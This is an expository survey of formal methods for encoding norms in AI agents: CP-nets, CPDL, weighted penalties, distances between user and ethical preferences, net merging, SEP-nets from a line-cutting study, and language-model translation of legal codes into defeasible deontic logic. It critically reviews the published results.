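No CP-net with these two variables can rank a proper operation first and doing nothing second, as the hospital wants. A CP-net ranks one outcome above another only if a chain of improvements, each changing one variable, leads from the lower outcome to the higher. The first improvement on doing nothing must therefore be either operating without anaesthesia or anaesthetising without operating, so one of these would also rank above doing nothing.

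CPDL can express the ranking because a duty's content can be a conjunction. O(s ∧ a) ranks the proper operation above the other three worlds, while O(¬s | ¬a) and O(¬a | ¬s) rank doing nothing above doing only one of s and a. The problem therefore comes from the restriction to single literals, which made the translation into CP-nets possible.

Merging the two variables into one with four values would also work, but as with dogs and fences, the ranking would no longer come from separate norms. Merging can also make comparisons harder. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, with three or more values per variable and incomplete tables, searching for a sequence of improvements is not in NP, even if the graph is a simple chain.

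### Adding importance or weights

With a TCP-net (the T stands for trade-offs), the town can state that dogs matter more than paint, which ranks a blue house without a dog above a white house with one. But each such statement applies to only a pair of variables. Anna has no dog, but her house isn't white and her hedge isn't trimmed. Carla's only violation is her dog. Even if dogs matter more than paint and more than hedges, a TCP-net does not rank Anna's house above Carla's, because removing Carla's dog can make up for worse paint or a worse hedge, but not both.

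In 2004 Nic Wilson proposed a more general language of conditional preference theories. Each statement specifies which variables can change without affecting the preference. For example, "No dog is better than a dog, whatever happens to the paint and the hedge" ranks Anna's house above Carla's in one step. Goldsmith and colleagues point out that comparing worlds in this language is PSPACE-complete, as it is for GCP-nets. The town also has to decide which variables matter more, and it can contradict itself in a new way, by ranking dogs above paint in one statement and paint above dogs in another.

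Neither extension solves the surgical robot problem. A statement that a better value of one variable outweighs changes in others also covers the case in which the others do not change. So if anything ranks above doing nothing, some change to a single variable must also rank above it, and the hospital faces the same choice as before. Ranking norms by priority avoids this because it compares whole worlds by the norms they satisfy. It gives the right order if the norm about anaesthesia comes first.

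Numerical weights avoid it as well. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) contrasts qualitative CP-nets with soft constraints, which express preferences quantitatively. In the simplest version, each norm has a penalty, and the world with the lower total is better. Suppose the hospital sets the penalty at 5 for not operating today, 10 for operating without anaesthesia and 1 for needless anaesthesia.

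| World | Norms violated | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| operate with anaesthesia | none | 0 |
| do neither | O(s) | 5 |
| anaesthetise only | O(s) and O(¬a \| ¬s) | 6 |
| operate without anaesthesia | O(a \| s) | 10 |

This is the ranking the hospital wanted, and the robot waits when there is no anaesthetic. With weights, comparing two worlds takes one pass through the norms, whatever the shape of the graph. Finding the best world means minimising the total penalty, which is NP-hard once some facts are fixed, even for norms without cycles, because any satisfiability problem can be reduced to it. In an acyclic CP-net without weights, by contrast, the best world is easy to find but two worlds are hard to compare.

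Someone also has to choose the penalties, and small ones can add up. If postponing the operation breaks six minor rules about schedules and paperwork, at a penalty of 1 each, the total penalty for waiting is 11 and the robot operates on a conscious patient after all. The hospital can prevent this by making the penalty for operating without anaesthesia larger than the sum of all the others, which in effect puts that norm first in a priority list. Weights also make every pair of worlds comparable. A house with John's bobcat has the same total as the same house without it, so the bobcat gets the same status as a cat.

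## Comparing an agent's own preferences with the norms

An agent usually acts for a user, who may want things the norms forbid. Two years before CPDL, Andrea Loreggia was already working on this problem with Francesca Rossi, Nicholas Mattei and Brent Venable. They proposed giving the agent two CP-nets, one for the user's preferences and one for the ethical priorities, and measuring the distance between them. The agent follows the user's preferences if the distance is small and looks for a compromise if it is large.

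The idea draws on earlier work. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, in *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, credit the economist Amartya Sen, who suggested in 1974 that a morality could be a ranking of preference rankings. A distance also provides such a ranking, because it orders people's preferences by how close they are to the ethical ones. In 2016, Greene, Rossi and colleagues, in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, proposed adapting CP-nets and soft constraints to ethical principles for settings where people and machines decide together.

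### Counting the disagreements

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, start from Kendall's tau distance, a standard measure that counts the pairs two rankings put in opposite orders. A CP-net may leave some pairs unranked, so they add a penalty p for those. Each pair of worlds contributes:

- 0 if both nets rank it the same way, or neither ranks it
- 1 if the nets rank it in opposite ways
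- p if only one of the nets ranks it, where 0.5 ≤ p < 1

The distance is the sum of these contributions divided by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks, so it lies between 0 and 1. The penalty p must be at least 0.5 to satisfy the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Two nets that rank a pair in opposite ways are 1 apart on that pair. A third net that leaves the pair unranked is p away from each, so the detour through it is 2p, which must be at least 1.

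Consider two residents of Mary's town. Bob wants a dog but accepts both rules about fences. Emma agrees with Mary about everything except that she wants no fence round a dog. Mary's norms rank the four worlds in a single line, from "no dog, no fence" down to "dog, no fence". Bob's net also gives a single line:

dog, fence > dog, no fence > no dog, no fence > no dog, fence

Emma never wants a dog or a fence. Her CP-net ranks "no dog, no fence" first and "dog, fence" last, and it does not rank the other two worlds against each other.

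| Better under the norms | Worse under the norms | Bob | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|
| no dog, no fence | no dog, fence | agrees | agrees |
| no dog, no fence | dog, fence | reverses | agrees |
| no dog, no fence | dog, no fence | reverses | agrees |
| no dog, fence | dog, fence | reverses | agrees |
| no dog, fence | dog, no fence | reverses | unranked |
| dog, fence | dog, no fence | agrees | reverses |

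Bob reverses four of the six pairs, so his distance from the norms is about 0.67. Emma reverses only one, and the unranked pair adds a penalty p, so her distance is (1 + p)/6, which is 0.25 when p is 0.5. By this measure her preferences are much more ethical than Bob's, although the one rule she rejects protects the neighbours from a loose dog.

### Faster approximations

Nine yes-or-no variables give 512 worlds and about 130,000 pairs of worlds. Deciding how a net ranks a pair can require a search. Loreggia and colleagues therefore define two approximations that work directly on the tables.

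The more accurate one, O-CPD, requires an order of the variables in which parents come before children in both nets. It uses this order to turn each net into a complete ranking, and then counts the reversed pairs. There is a shortcut that avoids writing out the rankings. First give each variable the same parents in both nets, copying rows where necessary. Each row on which the nets then disagree adds

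2^(l − k) / (2^n − 1)

to the distance, where n is the number of variables, l is the number that come later in the order, and k is the number of parents. Bob disagrees about the dog, which has one later variable and no parents, so his distance is 2/3. Emma disagrees about one row for the fence, which has no later variables and one parent, so hers is 1/6. This is a third less than her exact distance, because the approximation fills in the pair she left unranked and happens to fill it in Mary's way.

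The formula weights the first variable so heavily that disagreement about it always produces a distance above one half. If the town regulates ten variables and the fence comes last, Emma's disagreement counts for only 1/2046.

The order can also be arbitrary. Suppose a town bans dogs and requires white houses, and a resident disagrees only about the paint. The exact distance is 0.5 when p is 0.5. O-CPD gives 2/3 if paint comes first and 1/3 if dogs come first, and the norms don't determine which order to use.

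The other approximation, I-CPD, needs no common order. It weights each row by the number of variables that depend directly on the row's variable. As printed, the formula for its largest possible value counts each variable once instead of once per row, so someone who reversed all of Mary's norms would be at a distance of 6/5. Counting every row corrects this and again gives distances of 2/3 for Bob and 1/6 for Emma.

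Loreggia and colleagues had no real data, so they generated 1,000 random nets for each size from two to nine variables. For nine variables, computing the exact distance took about 33 seconds per pair of nets, and the approximations took 27 milliseconds. They also tested whether the approximations could tell which of two nets was closer to a third. O-CPD was wrong about 9% of the time and I-CPD about 13%.

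The reported average error in the distance itself was never more than 10%. But in the formula printed for this average, overestimates cancel underestimates, so individual errors can be much larger, as Emma's is. This matters when whether an agent may follow its user depends only on the distance. With a threshold of 0.2, Emma would fail the test if the distance were computed exactly but pass if it were approximated.

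Their case for needing approximations is plausible but unproven. They argue that even deciding whether the distance is zero takes more than polynomial time unless P equals NP. This can't be right for the acyclic nets they consider. Once we remove arrows that make no difference, two such nets produce the same order only if their tables are identical, which is easy to check. They only conjecture that computing distances in general is hard.

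Later in 2018, the group trained a neural network to estimate the distance (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, *CPMetric*, 2018). They used pairs of random nets with three to seven variables, labelled with their exact distances. Two matching encoders each take one net as input, represented by one matrix for its graph and another for its tables, and further layers predict the distance from the encoders' output. The group reports that the network estimates distances faster and more accurately than I-CPD.

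*Metric Learning for Value Alignment* reports less favourable results for deciding whether a course of action is closer to the user's preferences or to the ethical ones, a task that Loreggia and colleagues consider necessary for aligning an agent's values with ours. They tested 1,000 triples of nets for each size.

| Variables | Best CPMetric version, correct | I-CPD, correct | CPMetric, time | I-CPD, time |
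|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.8% | 91.8% | 0.087 ms | 0.69 ms |
| 5 | 89.4% | 90.8% | 0.100 ms | 1.85 ms |
| 7 | 85.1% | 89.9% | 0.138 ms | 4.65 ms |

The network was less accurate at every size. It was over thirty times faster at seven variables, but an agent checking its user's wishes can surely wait five milliseconds. The design also doesn't extend easily to large nets. The matrix for the tables has a column for every combination of the other variables, so twenty variables require over ten million entries, and the design loses the compactness of the CP-net.

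### When are preferences close enough?

Rossi and Mattei (2019), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe how the agent uses the distance:

1. Measure the distance between the user's net and the ethical net.
2. If it is below a threshold, let the user's preferences decide.
3. Otherwise, go down the user's ranking until a decision is close enough to the ethical ones. A second threshold defines "close enough".

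Suppose the first threshold is 0.3, and the second limits how many places a world may stand below the ethical best. Bob fails the first test, so the agent looks through his ranking, and how much he loses depends on the second threshold. His favourite world, "dog, fence", is two places below the ethical best. If the limit is two places, he gets what he wanted. If the limit is one, the agent rejects both worlds with a dog and settles on "no dog, no fence", his third choice out of four. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, 2018) reports experiments in which conforming to the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions by the user's own standards.

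Emma passes the first test, so the agent never applies the second one to her. This is often harmless, since her favourite world is also Mary's. But if her partner brings home a dog and refuses to part with it, the agent follows her preferences and leaves the dog unfenced, which is the worst of the four worlds. Any first threshold strict enough to stop Emma from following her preferences also stops Bob from following his, even though he would have fenced his dog.

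The measure is reasonable for first choices, since Bob would break a rule at the first opportunity, while Emma would do so only if there were already a dog. But contrary-to-duty norms apply when the first choice is no longer available. If we compare only the two worlds with a dog, the result is the opposite, since Bob agrees with the norms completely and Emma disagrees completely. An agent could therefore fix the facts before measuring the distance, as it does when it looks for the best world. It could also test every decision against the best world still open, whether or not the user has passed the first test.

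The distance also penalises people for having tastes the norms don't cover. Dogs, fences and bobcats give eight worlds. John agrees with Mary about dogs and fences and likes having a bobcat. He never reverses any of her comparisons, but he ranks ten pairs that her norms leave unranked, and each adds a penalty of p. The total is divided by 22, the number of pairs ranked by at least one of the two nets, so his distance is 5/22, or about 0.23, when p is 0.5. Emma, if she has no view on bobcats, remains at 0.25. If John also wants a pond, which the town has not regulated either, his distance rises to about 0.34. The measure then rates him as less ethical than Emma, who wants dogs to run loose, even though he agrees with all the norms.

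Counting only the pairs that the norms rank would reduce John's distance to zero. The result would no longer be a distance in the mathematical sense, because it would treat the two nets differently, but norms and preferences have different roles here anyway. The definition also needs a rule for ties. Without one, it is unclear how to treat a resident who likes cats when the town expressly leaves that choice to her.

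It is also unclear why the procedure should use a threshold. Loreggia and colleagues say that ethical priorities should override preferences when the two conflict, but the procedure tolerates any conflict that is small enough. The open questions Rossi and Mattei list include how to weigh preferences against ethical boundaries, who should decide the boundaries, and how the boundaries should change over time. A designer could make the most important rules hard constraints and use the distance only for the rest, but someone would have to decide which rules are the most important.

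### Giving the norms precedence

Merging the two nets into one avoids the threshold. In *Enriching a CP-Net by Asymmetric Merging*, Henckens, Mohajeri Parizi and Sileno (2021) give one net precedence and use the other only to fill its gaps. They point out that legal systems often need such precedence, since newer norms usually override older ones and higher authorities override lower ones.

The method first expands both nets so that every row specifies the values of all the other variables. It then adds to the first net any variables that only the second contains, and copies the second net's preferences into any corresponding rows that are empty in the first. If a variable has more than two values and the first net ranks only some of them, the method inserts the missing values wherever this is compatible with the existing order. Finally, it compresses the rows again, keeping all of the first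 net's strict preferences.

If Mary's norms come first, they fill every row for dogs and fences, so Bob's and Emma's preferences can't change anything there. Bob gets no dog, and if Emma ends up with a dog, she also gets a fence. The town has no norm about bobcats, so John's preference fills that row and the agent does what he wants.

The row for cats is harder to handle because it contains a tie. A tie already mentions both values, so the rules for copying and inserting leave no place to add a resident's preference for a cat. Henckens and colleagues say that merging can remove a tie, but their rules do not show how this would happen in a yes-or-no row. Read strictly, the method lets the agent act on a preference for bobcats, which the town has never considered, but not on a preference for cats, which the town has expressly permitted. At this stage, a liberty should instead work like an empty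 row, so that the user's preference can break the tie.

The order of the nets matters. In one of Henckens and colleagues' examples, an agent adapts to its society's preferences only when they do not conflict with its own. If we put Bob's net first in the same way, he still wishes for a dog and Mary's ban has no effect.

Merging two consistent nets can also produce an inconsistent one. Suppose a town has both of Mary's rules about fences but no rule about dogs. A resident wants a guard dog if there is no fence, but would rather not have a dog if there is a fence. The merged net has the same kind of cycle as in the example of the two neighbours' house colours. The agent gets a dog, puts up a fence, gives up the dog, takes the fence down and starts again, although the resident could easily comply with the town's rules. Henckens and colleagues note that merging can create cycles in the graph,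 and leave handling them to future work.

The estimated upper bound of O(n⁵) time for merging with n variables seems too low. A preference that depends on no other variable expands into one row for each combination of the other variables. With twenty yes-or-no variables, that is 524,288 rows. An implementation would have to avoid the full expansion to handle a long list of norms.

### Combining the views of several people

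The ethical net may have to represent many people who disagree. Loreggia and colleagues show that their distance justifies a simple way of voting. The residents vote on one variable at a time, parents first, so they settle whether to have dogs before they vote on fences. This method picks the outcome that would win in the nearest unanimous electorate, where "nearest" means the smallest total O-CPD.

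More recent work looks for a whole net that represents the group. *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* (2023) measures disagreement only on pairs of worlds that differ in a single variable. The dog-and-fence example has four such pairs, of which Bob reverses two and Emma one, so Emma still disagrees less than Bob, but the gap is smaller. Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, give a simple and fast method. For a class of nets that includes all those whose graph is a tree, the total disagreement is guaranteed to be at most a third above the minimum.

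Preferences are easier to compare exactly if each person also states which variables matter most. *An Efficient Algorithm To Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees* (2018) makes this kind of comparison for a related notation, which ranks two worlds by the most important variable on which they differ.

All these methods count people or pairs, so enough people like Emma could vote the safety rule away. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) looks instead for a middle ground that every party can accept. A middle ground may contain too little to settle a decision on its own, but it preserves agreement among all the stakeholders, which a compromise or a vote can lose. This is only a partial answer for a town's safety rules, since Emma's objection would also exclude the rule about fencing dogs from the middle ground.

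### CP-nets inside agent programs

A distance or a merged net is useful only if a program uses it to decide how to act. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a widely used way to program agents. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans. When an event occurs or the agent adopts a goal, it selects a suitable plan and commits to it.

*Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) adds preferences to this model. Earlier work by Mohajeriparizi and co-authors used CP-nets to rank plans. The programmer labelled each basic action with its expected effects, and a compiler used the labels to order the plans before the agent started running. The newer method works while the agent runs and helps it decide exactly what to achieve when a goal leaves that open.

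Their example is an agent that must go to a restaurant and order a meal. It knows two restaurants, two soups, two main courses and two wines, so once it has arrived there are eight possible meals. By default, programs of this kind take the first option that works, so the agent leaves the French restaurant where it is standing and goes to the Italian one. With preferences, it chooses an option that no other option beats. The preferences are ordinary "if … then" rules whose conditions can be anything the agent can infer from its beliefs. They can also rank one value above another regardless of the values of certain other variables, as in Wilson's conditional preference theories.

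The examples concern what a user likes, but norms could take the same form. If John tells his agent to get a pet without saying which kind, the agent would avoid dogs because of Mary's ban. Her liberty to keep a cat would be harder to include, because for simplicity the method covers only strict preferences.

The duty to fence a dog is harder to handle, because preferences in this design only fill in details mentioned in a goal the agent already has. If a dog wanders into the garden and stays, a fence becomes obligatory, but the preference for a fence does not give the agent the goal of building one. A programmer could write a separate plan that responds to the dog's arrival, but the duty would then be in the plan library. If Mary repealed the rule and someone updated only the CP-net, the agent would still build fences.

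## Obtaining the norms from people's judgements and written rules

Mary's norms were given in advance, but someone building a real agent has to find out what the norms are. Researchers have tried to do this both by asking people what is acceptable and by translating existing written rules.

### When people accept cutting in line

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the exceptions people make to the rule "no cutting in line". The group, which includes Loreggia, Mattei and Rossi, who had earlier worked on the distance between CP-nets, wrote 25 short scenarios. Of these, 12 are set in a deli, 7 outside a bathroom and 6 at airport security. In each one, somebody has a reason for going straight to the front. For example, a customer has dropped his soup spoon, one passenger's flight leaves in twenty minutes, and another's leaves in three hours.

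They recruited 407 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, Mechanical Turk, and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant was assigned to one location and said yes or no to cutting in line in the scenarios set there. Participants also gave seven ratings per scenario. Five were about how much better or worse off cutting would make the line as a whole, the first, middle and last person in it, and the person who cuts. The sixth was about what would happen if everyone in that situation cut, and the seventh was about how likely the situation was.

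Acceptance of cutting in line varied by degrees across scenarios, whereas a flat ban would make it low in all of them. A ban that applied only to people who want the main service, such as buying food at the deli, did not fit the answers either. These averages don't rule out simple rules, because participants might each follow a different one. The ratings are better evidence that people weigh consequences. The rating for "what if everyone did this?" correlated most strongly with the judgements. Harm to others also mattered, but the benefit to the person cutting had no clear effect.

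Some of the other findings are weaker. Awad and colleagues conclude that location can influence the judgement directly, because answers about the airport differed sharply from those about the deli and the bathroom. But the reasons for cutting also differed at the airport, and only one reason, a forgotten jacket, appears in two locations, so the difference in answers could come from the reasons. They also tested whether location affects the ratings, and found differences in 5 of 21 comparisons at the usual 5% level. Only one of these would remain after a standard correction for making 21 comparisons, the difference between the deli and the bathroom in how likely people thought the scenarios were.

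### Adding scenarios and evaluations to a CP-net

To represent these judgements, Awad and colleagues extend CP-nets to SEP-nets (for scenario, evaluation and preference), which have three kinds of variables:

- Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the location and the reason for cutting. They have no parents and no preferences.
- Evaluation variables hold estimates, such as how much the last person in line would suffer. A function computes each estimate from the scenario and possibly from other estimates.
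- Preference variables have ordinary CP-net tables, and can depend on variables of all three kinds. In this study the only one is the judgement, with the values "OK to cut" and "not OK to cut".

Two worlds are comparable only if they have the same scenario and estimates. An arrow directly from the location to the judgement represents a quick decision by rule, and a path through the estimates represents slower deliberation.

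A CP-net with blank rows can already distinguish scenarios, as Mary's net does with bobcats. The evaluation variables are the real addition. Seven ratings with 101 possible values each would need a table with more than 100 trillion rows, so they must be condensed before the net can use them.

In 2022 the SEP-net was only a representation, drawn from statistical tests on the answers. The version published in 2024 in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* also tested it as a predictor. Given a location, a reason and one participant's ratings, the program predicted whether that participant would accept cutting. The program's simpler version divides the scale of each rating into four ranges. For each rating except the cutter's own benefit, it looks up whether most people with a rating in the same range said "yes" or "no" to the same scenario. It then predicts the majority of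 these answers or, in a tie, the more common answer for that location.

Awad and colleagues trained each method on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report the results in a short summary with the same title.

| Method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-net with tables | 78.7% | 22 ms |
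| XGBoost (decision trees) | 78.7% | 109 ms |
| SEP-net with support vector machines | 78.3% | 259 ms |
| random forest | 76.5% | 303 ms |
| ensemble of neural networks | 71.7% | 182 s |
| single support vector machine | 71.2% | 6.2 s |

The best SEP-net only ties with XGBoost, which ran with its default settings, although, according to the summary, SEP-nets outperform standard machine learning methods. The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline that ignores the ratings and predicts the most common answer for each scenario, so we can't tell how much the ratings contribute.

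Awad and colleagues want to capture people's ability to judge cases they have never seen before. The tested program can't do this because it has a separate table for each reason. If someone wants to cut in line because his dog has run off with his wallet, the program has no table for that reason. The test also uses little of what CP-nets can do. With a single preference variable, each scenario has only two outcomes, so there are no chains of improvements to follow and the net works as an ordinary classifier.

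The judgements still have to be turned into norms. Suppose most people accept cutting to replace a dropped spoon, so the table ranks "OK to cut" above "not OK to cut". They are accepting a liberty, so "OK" should become a tie between cutting and waiting, and only "not OK" should become an obligation to wait. If we instead read the ranking like a row in Mary's net, with cutting better than waiting, everyone who drops a spoon has a duty to jump the queue. The general rule against cutting also needs a condition that excludes every accepted reason for cutting. A plain O(¬c), where c stands for cutting, would cover people who have dropped their spoons and contradict the tie.

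Someone also has to decide how many people must accept an exception before it counts. Awad and colleagues describe their study as descriptive ethics, which examines what people think is right, not what is right. A majority could be wrong about airport queues or about more serious matters.

### Learning a CP-net from answers

A program can also learn a CP-net by asking someone to compare pairs of worlds that differ in one variable. For example, it might ask, "If a house has a dog, is it better with a fence or without?" The person can prefer either option, call them equally good or have no view. If the program already knows which variables depend on which, it needs one answer per row. Mary's net has seven rows, so seven answers are enough.

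The program usually doesn't know the dependencies. Mary's view of fences might also depend on cats or paint. With twenty variables, asking about every pair of worlds that differ in one variable would take about ten million questions.

A program can do much better if each variable has only a few parents. Suppose there are twenty variables, and Mary wants a fence in one situation but not in another that differs in all nineteen other variables. The program starts from the first situation, changes about half of the nineteen variables to their values in the second, and asks Mary again. If her answer changes, at least one of the changed variables matters; otherwise, at least one of the remaining variables does. The program keeps halving the list in this way and finds a parent of the fence after at most five questions.

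The program still has to find two situations with different answers, which it can do by trying situations at random. If the fence has one or two parents, each answer is correct in at most three quarters of the situations, so twenty random questions miss the dependence only about three times in a thousand. After finding one parent, the program holds it fixed at each of its values and searches for a second. Learning a net with twenty variables and at most two parents each takes roughly a thousand questions in total.

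That is far fewer than ten million, but still too many to ask most mayors. The method also assumes that people answer consistently, and one careless answer can send the search into the wrong half of the list. It would help to ask Mary directly what her view of fences depends on, then use the questions about particular houses to check her reply.

Watching what people choose is less trouble for them but reveals less. If a resident buys a blue house without a dog instead of a white house with one, her net need not rank the first above the second, because she may have had no view and just needed somewhere to live. When the houses differ in several ways, as these do, her choice also doesn't show which difference mattered.

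People who behave well also rarely face the situations that contrary-to-duty norms cover. If everyone in Mary's town obeys the ban on dogs, nobody has to decide whether to fence one in. An agent that learns only from such people would learn the ban but not what to do after someone has broken it.

### Duties and tastes

Even a complete record of choices isn't enough to distinguish duties from tastes. Suppose Emma has no dog. She may dislike dogs, or she may love them and be obeying the ban. The program records "no dog over dog" in both cases, but an Emma who loves dogs will get one if Mary repeals the ban. Comparing a user's preferences with the norms requires two nets, one for each, and the program can't tell from Emma's choice which net the row belongs in.

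Asking about other people can help distinguish someone's preferences from her beliefs about duty. If Emma merely dislikes dogs, she may not mind her neighbour having one, but if she thinks there is a duty not to have dogs, she will usually think it applies to the neighbour too. This test isn't perfect either, because she might object to the neighbour's dog only because it barks. Changing the rule, or asking what she would do if it changed, gives further evidence.

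The participants in the line-cutting study judged what was acceptable for someone else, and such judgements are closer to duties than their own choices would be. But an example that Awad and colleagues use to introduce CP-nets does not distinguish duties from personal choices. In it, a man never lets anyone cut in front of him at the airport, for security reasons. Elsewhere he lets people cut if he is on time but not if he is late. The first preference looks like respect for a rule and the second like a matter of convenience, yet a single table records both as judgements about whether cutting is OK.

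### Translating a legal code with language models

Written rules usually state which things are duties, but translating them into deontic logic is laborious. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day and risks burning out. They tested whether large language models could write the first draft of the translation.

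Their target was defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. A rule has a list of conditions and a conclusion marked as obligatory, forbidden or permitted. If the conditions and the conclusion are plain literals, an obligation in this format is the same as O(q | p), and a prohibition is the same as O(¬q | p). Both would fit into a prescriptive CP-net, but a permission would fit only if the opposite were also permitted.

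Horner and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, all since superseded, on the complaint-handling part of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, divided into 22 short passages. Their best prompt included three worked examples and instructions to name the basic propositions, find the "if … then" structure, identify the duties and permissions, and write the rules, in that order.

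They graded the results with six questions. The first is whether the rules cover everything in the passage, and a "no" halves the score. The other five apply to each rule separately:

1. Is it well formed?
2. Does it mean something the text supports?
3. Are the obligations, permissions and negations correct?
4. Are the conditions right?
5. Are the names of the propositions clear, and are they reused where appropriate?

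A rule that fails one question also fails all the later ones. The score for a passage is the average share of these five questions that its rules pass, halved if something is missing. A rule that turns a permission to close a complaint into a duty to close it passes the first two questions and so scores 2/5, although an agent that followed it would do the wrong thing every time. Horner and colleagues therefore also use a stricter score that counts only perfect translations.

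In a second comparison, they matched the models' rules with 52 rules written by experts. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and method | Rules written | Right conclusion | Right conclusion and conditions | Share of the 52 expert rules fully matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 44 | 36 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 42 | 32 | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 30 | 29 | 56% |
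| GPT-4o, best fine-tuned version | 45 | 41 | 36 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1, naming propositions first | 44 | 36 | 27 | 52% |

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 44 passages from other parts of the code. One round of training helped, but further rounds made the results worse. An older system based on hand-written grammar rules had fully matched 67% of the expert rules, but the two studies counted the expert rules differently, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

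In this comparison, the models never confused obligations, prohibitions and permissions, but they made more mistakes with the conditions. GPT-4o found the right conclusion for 42 rules, and ten of these had conditions that did not match the experts' version. Some rules in the experiments had too many or too few conditions, and some joined conditions with "and" where "or" was the correct reading of the law.

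Exceptions were another source of error. Under the code, a supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. One translation listed all the cases in which closing is permitted but left out the general ban. A net built from it would have a blank row for closing a complaint without any of these grounds, like the row for John's bobcat, and an agent might take that as permission.

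Another translation included the ban, but only for cases where none of the exceptions applied. Horner and colleagues count this as a mistake, because in their logic a general ban is enough and the permissions can override it. In a CP-net, the restricted ban is correct, because one norm cannot override another. So whether a translation is correct depends partly on the logic it is written for.

The override also needs a statement of which rule prevails. Horner and colleagues explain that the logic requires one when two applicable rules conflict, but they left these statements out of their translations because few passages called for them. Without one, the ban on closing complaints and the permission to close them with consent block each other.

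References between clauses also failed. For the rule about closing complaints, the models created propositions such as "clause 8.2.1(c) complied with" but did not use them when translating clause 8.2.1(c) itself. Nothing could then establish that the supplier had complied, so that part of the rule could never apply.

Inconsistent names cause a similar problem. The experts used one proposition for complaints that the supplier can resolve in 15 days, while the models produced several variants, and o4-mini used 96 propositions where the experts used 69. In a CP-net, each variant would be a separate variable, so the consistency check could miss a conflict between a duty that uses one variant and a ban that uses another. When the researchers gave the models a list of earlier names, the models reused them more often, but sometimes in the wrong places.

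Some of the models' apparent errors were mistakes by the experts. For example, suppliers must explain how they prioritise complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timeframe or wants urgent treatment. The experts had translated only the first condition, so models that translated both lost marks for the extra rules.

Experts also disagree with one another. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed on the meaning of only about 3% of the rules. After they settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A model that matches 69% of one set of expert rules isn't necessarily better than a human coder, because those rules came from a different text. But the experiment suggests that no model could match every expert, and that fixing the vocabulary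 first may help as much as a better model.

More recent work applies language models to other areas of law. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), people check AI translations of the European Union's data protection regulation into formal rules. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) covers tax law, where a model can either answer a legal question itself or translate the law for a separate program that works out the answer.

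### Testing language models on deontic reasoning

A model that translates norms or reasons about them must correctly infer what follows from them. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a benchmark with 11 basic patterns of inference about obligation and permission, all valid in SDL, and 8 patterns of normative syllogism, in which a conclusion follows from two premises.

The benchmark also covers inferences on which SDL and ordinary judgement differ. One is Ross's step from a duty to post the letter to a duty to post it or burn it. In another, called free choice, a host says that you may have tea or coffee, and you conclude that you may have tea. SDL does not allow this step, because in SDL the host's statement is true even if only coffee is allowed. A model cannot match both SDL and people's judgements on these inferences, so a single score for "correct" answers could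 hide which of the two it follows.

CPDL would give a third set of answers. Ross's step is invalid in CPDL, as most people judge it to be. Free choice holds in a restricted form. If tea or coffee is permitted, then having only tea is at least as good as having neither, so tea is permitted if you don't have coffee. But tea is not permitted unconditionally, because having both might be worse than having only coffee. The host arguably meant to give this restricted permission.

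Models can also make mistakes before they draw any inference. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) studies how modal expressions such as "must" and "ought" affect language models' normative judgements. These words don't reliably indicate duties. "You must try the cake" is a recommendation, while "smoking on board is an offence" is a prohibition that contains no such word. A translator that relied on them would add a duty to try the cake to Mary's ordinance and omit the ban on smoking.

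## Encoding norms as rules instead of preferences

Defeasible deontic logic encodes norms as rules instead of ranking worlds. A program applies the rules to the facts of a situation to derive what is obligatory in it. Horner and colleagues had language models translate the telecommunications code into this logic.

### Rules, exceptions and compensations

The conditions of a rule can be facts or other obligations, and its conclusion is a single literal. Rules come in three strengths:

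- A strict rule has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule, written ⇒, holds unless another rule defeats it.
- A defeater, written ⇝, establishes no duty of its own and only blocks the opposite duty. Permissions take this form.

A superiority relation determines which of two conflicting rules prevails. Mary's ordinance does not need one because its rules never require opposite things in the same situation.

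| Rule | Norm |
|---|---|
| r1: ⇒ ¬d | There must be no dog. |
| r2: d ⇒ f | If there is a dog, there must be a fence. |
| r3: ¬d ⇒ ¬f | If there is no dog, there must be no fence. |
| r4: f ⇒ w | If there is a fence, it must be white. |
| r5: ⇝ c and r6: ⇝ ¬c | Residents may have a cat or not. |

To derive an obligation, the program works like a lawyer preparing a case:

1. Find a strict or defeasible rule for the obligation whose conditions hold.
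2. List all the rules for the opposite conclusion whose conditions also hold.
3. For each of these, find a superior rule on the original side that also applies. If one opposing rule has no such answer, the obligation does not follow.

For a house with a dog and no fence, r1 creates a duty to have no dog, and r2 creates a duty to have a fence. The conditions of r3 do not hold, so it does not conflict with them. The program can therefore report two violations and name the rule behind each. As in Osherson and Weinstein's logic, the agent must recompute its duties after each step.

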